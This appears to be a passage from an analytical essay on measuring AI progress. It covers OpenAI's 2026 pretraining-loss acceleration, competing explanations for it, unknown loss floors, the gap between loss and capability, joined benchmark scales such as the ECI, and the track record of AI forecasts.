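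Two days later METR fitted two joined straight lines to the data. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The series covers 13 models, and the fit leaves out an unreleased one. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet* (2026), a Swedish news article, METR puts the speed-up at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

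The slow line fits the early years poorly. At 0.022 a year, loss would fall by only about 0.07 between late 2022 and February 2026, but it fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone, and those models came out a few months apart. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), points out that GPT-5.2 was hardly better on this measure than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. The larger GPT-4.5 was an exception, and steady improvement resumed with GPT-5.3. So the data look more like a drop, a long plateau and a second drop than like a slow decline that suddenly sped up.

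Anthropic published its own curve on 4 December. According to Techkoll, METR's researchers think Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat.

Nobody can rank the two companies by these numbers, because the test texts are different. GPT-3.5's 0.99 is far below the floor of 1.69 that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, but that floor doesn't apply to code, which is more predictable than web text. The tokenizer also affects the loss. If each token covers 10% more text, the loss per token rises from 0.91 to 1.00 for a model of unchanged quality. Measuring loss per byte instead of per token solves that problem, but the two companies would still need to score their models on the same text and each make sure that none of it had leaked into training.

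### Why OpenAI's loss fell faster

One explanation is that pretraining methods improved, perhaps with help from AI. According to Yang, Pachocki writes that AI has begun to contribute ideas for pretraining algorithms, and that a burst of fundamental advances could come as early as 2027. This would explain a continuing speed-up. But the published series is plotted by date and gives no compute figures, so it can't show how much of the fall came from better methods. Raschka (2026) asks for the same plot against training compute in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*.

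The forum writer gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, proposes a less dramatic explanation, that ordinary progress arrived late and all at once because a jump in compute was delayed. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026 it finished a model code-named Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition together. It could then use the computing capacity that had built up for several larger runs in quick succession. The timing is plausible, since gw puts the gap between Spud and GPT-6.2 at five to six months and cites outside estimates of three to four months for the largest runs.

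Anthropic's curve slightly favours gw's account. If a general advance in methods had caused the speed-up, a company whose pretraining had never stalled should show a similar bend, but Anthropic's bend is weaker. The two explanations overlap, though, because the stored-up research in gw's account consists of better methods.

The two rates give very different forecasts. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 takes about five months at 0.156 a year and about three years at 0.022 a year. A company that has used up a backlog would settle somewhere between these rates, but the series is too short to tell where.

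Third, the shape of the curve may be partly an artefact of measurement. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase reports that Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about the economics of AI, has this concern. The blog's author doubts it but notes that OpenAI admits the held-out sample is small. Another concern is that the chart doesn't correct for a new tokenizer that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. That change came in 2024, so it can't have caused a bend in 2026, but it could have made the plateau look flatter than it was. If the new tokens were 10% longer, an unchanged loss per token would mean that loss per character had fallen by 9%, and the true speed-up in 2026 would be smaller than sevenfold.

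Ord also objected that recent models train on more code, so a test on code would make them look better than they are. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov, 2026) offers some evidence against this. Ivanov measured the perplexity of openly available base models on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, all written after the models' training data ended. The three measures correlated strongly, and his main result hardly depended on which one he used. But his sample did not include OpenAI's models or OpenAI's code.

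### What the unknown floor changes

Yang reports Pachocki's acknowledgement that nobody knows the entropy of the test text. This makes it hard to say how large the recent improvement was. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 removed 16% of the reducible loss if the floor is zero, and 48% if it is 0.60. The next table gives the growth in effective compute that each assumed floor implies, with an exponent of 0.15:

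| Assumed floor | From 0.91 to 0.76 | From 0.76 to 0.69 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3 times | 1.9 times |
| 0.30 | 6.6 times | 3.0 times |
| 0.50 | 21 times | 8 times |
| 0.60 | 82 times | 46 times |
| 0.70 | 4,200 times | impossible |

The range is somewhat misleading, because a fit with a lower floor also has a smaller exponent. With no floor and Kaplan's exponent of 0.05, the first step takes 37 times as much effective compute and the second takes 7 times as much. Forecasting when a model will reach 0.69 still requires the floor or the compute figures, and OpenAI's series contains neither.

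A straight-line decline over time cannot continue for long. At 0.156 a year, it would go from 0.76 to zero in under five years, which is impossible for text with any uncertainty in it. If the floor is 0.60, the line would reach it in about a year.

Pachocki suggests that small improvements might matter more as loss gets lower, and the same arithmetic suggests why. If the floor is 0.60, a drop from 0.91 to 0.88 removes about a tenth of the remaining avoidable loss, while a drop from 0.70 to 0.67 removes almost a third. This doesn't establish whether ability tracks that fraction.

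### Equal loss, unequal ability

Pachocki's milestones describe in hindsight what happened at each level of loss. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. This seems right, because the methods that do work, such as the two-step predictions for OLMo 2, start from an existing test and from models that already score something on it. Nobody had a test of solving open problems on which, say, GPT-4 scored 2% and GPT-4.5 scored 5%. For the range of 0.68 to 0.70, the projection is only that something new will appear.

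Pretraining loss also doesn't capture the effects of later training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models with roughly equal pretraining loss. GPT-4o has a capability score of 127 and o3, a reasoning model, has 149, whereas a forecast based on loss would have predicted similar scores. Reinforcement learning accounts for much of the difference. The best models' scores on this kind of scale have been rising by about 17 points a year, so the gap between the two models represents more than a year of progress.

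Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). But as Techkoll reports, he adds that large-scale reinforcement learning brought big gains in capability with almost no change in loss.

Ivanov tried to measure how much of models' progress does not show up in their loss. He took 19 open reasoning models with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. He fitted each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, as a linear function of its release date and its base model's log-perplexity. At equal perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models improved by 13.3 points a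 year, so about half of their progress did not show up in the loss.

Among the 19 models, released over 18 months, later models also tend to have better pretraining, so the effects of pretraining and release date are hard to separate. Ivanov is also unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models. If developers could no longer lower their models' loss, they would presumably work more on reinforcement learning, and the 6.9 points could grow.

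Even for base models, lower loss doesn't guarantee higher accuracy. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows analytically that choosing the model with the lower perplexity sometimes means choosing the less accurate one. Suppose one model answers 90% of two-option questions correctly but gives its choice only 60% probability each time, for a loss of 0.55. A second model answers 85% correctly and gives its choice 85% probability each time. Its loss is lower, at 0.42, because its confidence matches its accuracy. Averaging over varied text makes such reversals less likely between models that are far apart, but not between close ones.

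The gap between loss and ability appeared again in METR's data. OpenAI's loss bends sharply in early 2026, but the ECI and METR's own index do not. In a research note of 5 December, which Techkoll summarises, METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggest that models also differ in how well they use a long written answer. OpenAI's models made much of their earlier progress by using long answers better and much of their recent progress in pretraining, so a combined index could rise steadily through both periods. This is a hypothesis that fits GPT-4o and o3 well, but METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports.

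### Do small exponents mean poor returns?

In *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), Ord argued that people had misread the scaling laws as good news. With Kaplan's exponent of 0.05, halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. The laws are impressively regular, but they describe very poor returns on added resources. Progress in the preceding years had depended on an enormous increase in those resources.

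Part of the reply is that the exponent was too small. Fitting the curve with a loss floor gives an exponent nearer 0.15, which lowers the compute needed to halve the reducible loss, but halving it still means multiplying compute by about a hundred.

Small gains in per-step accuracy can greatly lengthen the tasks that a model completes, so loss is the wrong unit for judging the returns to compute. But task length still grows less than proportionally with compute. If error falls as C^(−0.15), where C is compute, ten times the compute allows tasks 1.4 times as long, and even an exponent of 0.5 allows tasks only about three times as long. Returns would be more than proportional only if value grew much faster than task length. That may be so in some cases, since a proof of an open conjecture can be worth more than any number of solved homework problems, but scaling laws don't describe how value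 grows with task length.

The more successful reply is that effective compute grows quickly over time. If recipes improve threefold a year, it grows a hundredfold in a little over four years without any new hardware. Larger budgets, cheaper chips and reinforcement learning add to this growth. When effective compute grows exponentially, an ability that gains the same amount from every tenfold increase rises in a straight line over time, and one that grows as a power of compute rises exponentially. Progress can therefore be fast even when returns to compute are poor, as has happened since Ord wrote.

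Ord's argument is stronger as a claim about costs. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a price index from about 21,000 posted prices for using AI models. Quality-adjusted prices fell by about half each year, but the price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell. Users therefore get more capable systems without necessarily paying less for each task.

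Suppose effective compute has been growing tenfold a year, about threefold from bigger runs and threefold from better recipes. If spending stops growing and only the recipes keep improving, the yearly cut in reducible loss would drop from 29% to 15%, assuming an exponent of 0.15. It could drop further, because some recipes, such as Davidson's example of mixture of experts, give much of their benefit only when runs get larger. Davidson thinks this effect is probably small if companies measure their gains every few months, but he had to guess how they measure them.

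### Saturated benchmarks and joined scales

Forecasts of ability need a scale with room above the best models' scores. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score near its ceiling. Such scores show that the models can do nearly everything on the test. They don't show that progress has stopped, or which of two models near the top is better, since faulty questions may decide their order. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) mentions this problem, adding that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

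The ECI, from the research group Epoch AI, gets round this by joining many tests into one scale. Each model has an ability θ, and each test has a difficulty d and a steepness k. The expected score is

score = 1/(1 + e^(−k(θ − d)))

This is the familiar logistic curve with ability in place of log compute. A fitting procedure finds the abilities, difficulties and steepnesses that best match all the published scores together. Nobody has to run every model on every test, provided that enough models have scores on neighbouring tests. Here are two invented tests with k = 0.15, one with a difficulty of 120 and the other with 150:

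| Ability, θ | Easier test | Harder test |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 18% | 0.2% |
| 130 | 82% | 4.7% |
| 150 | 98.9% | 50% |
| 170 | 99.9% | 95% |

The two strongest models score only one point apart on the easier test, and the two weakest both score very low on the harder one. The models at 130 and 150 have measurable scores on both tests, and each has an informative score on at least one, which links the two tests on a single scale. When the harder test saturates, a still harder one extends the scale.

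The formula also shows how quickly a test becomes less precise as scores approach 100%. With n questions, the standard error of an ability estimate is 1/(k√(np(1 − p))), where p is the share answered correctly. For 500 questions and the same steepness, the standard error is 0.6 points when the model scores 50%, 3 points at 99% and more than 9 points at 99.9%. Faulty questions distort the estimates even more. If errors in the answer key cap the score at 95% and the formula assumes a ceiling of 100%, every very strong model appears to be about 20 points above the test's difficulty, however able it is.

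A joined scale ranks models more reliably than it measures the distances between them. Zhu built a similar scale and then removed benchmarks whose questions might have leaked into training data. The ranking barely changed, with a correlation of 0.998, but the estimated yearly fall in prices changed by 0.49 log points, which is large compared with the main estimate of 0.73. A claim that progress has doubled in speed relies on the distances between models, which are the part of the scale that depends most on the choice of tests.

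Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compares four measures of AI progress. Three sped up around the time reasoning models arrived. A single straight line best fit the fourth, which is based on a programming test called WeirdML V2. In that test, a model has only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and recent reinforcement learning has not focused on this setting. The speed-up may therefore be real but limited to the kinds of work that developers trained models for.

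A single score also doesn't show where a model is strong or weak. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists GPT-6 Astra at the top of the index in September 2026, with a score of 166, and notes that it led on mathematics but not on software engineering.

A frontier trend can also change slope because a different company takes the lead. In a comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist separates the ECI by company. OpenAI's slope roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, and each company's trend was roughly straight before and after. Nostalgebraist suggests that both companies got the same one-off speed-up from large-scale reinforcement learning, at different times. On this reading, there is no reason to expect a third doubling, though someone who saw only the frontier might expect one.

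### The record of forecasts

Loss forecasts for a single recipe, such as Marin's for Delphi, have a good record. Forecasts for the whole field have been much less accurate, and those of benchmark scores have mostly been too low.

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what had happened, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The general public and superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who had expected faster progress than most, had predicted that models would reach 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

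On an S-curve, a forecaster can miss a score by 62 percentage points without completely misjudging the trend. The odds of a right answer at 94% are about 33 times the odds at 32%. On a test with the steepness used in the table above, that gap is 23 points of ability, or about 17 months at the frontier's recent pace, though FrontierMath may be steeper or flatter. Either way, while a benchmark is in the middle of its curve, an error of a year or so in the date produces a very large error in the score. Forecasters would do better to predict a range of dates for when models will reach 50%.

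Other forecasts have been too high. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projected task lengths with data from inside OpenAI and Google on the length of real research tasks that models complete 80% of the time. Estimates that convert ECI scores into METR's task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The original AI 2027 scenario, a well-known forecast of rapid progress, was more than 110 times each company's figure.

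At METR's older rate of one doubling every seven months, a factor of 33 is about three years of progress. So the same models can be well ahead of forecasts on a mathematics benchmark and well behind them on research work. Naam attributes the gap to real work being messier than test tasks. The projections also rely on two conversions, from index to task length and from test tasks to real ones, and nobody had checked the second against company data before. Naam finds that the gap widened between June and October 2026, so forecasters would have to predict how it changes rather than always divide by 33.
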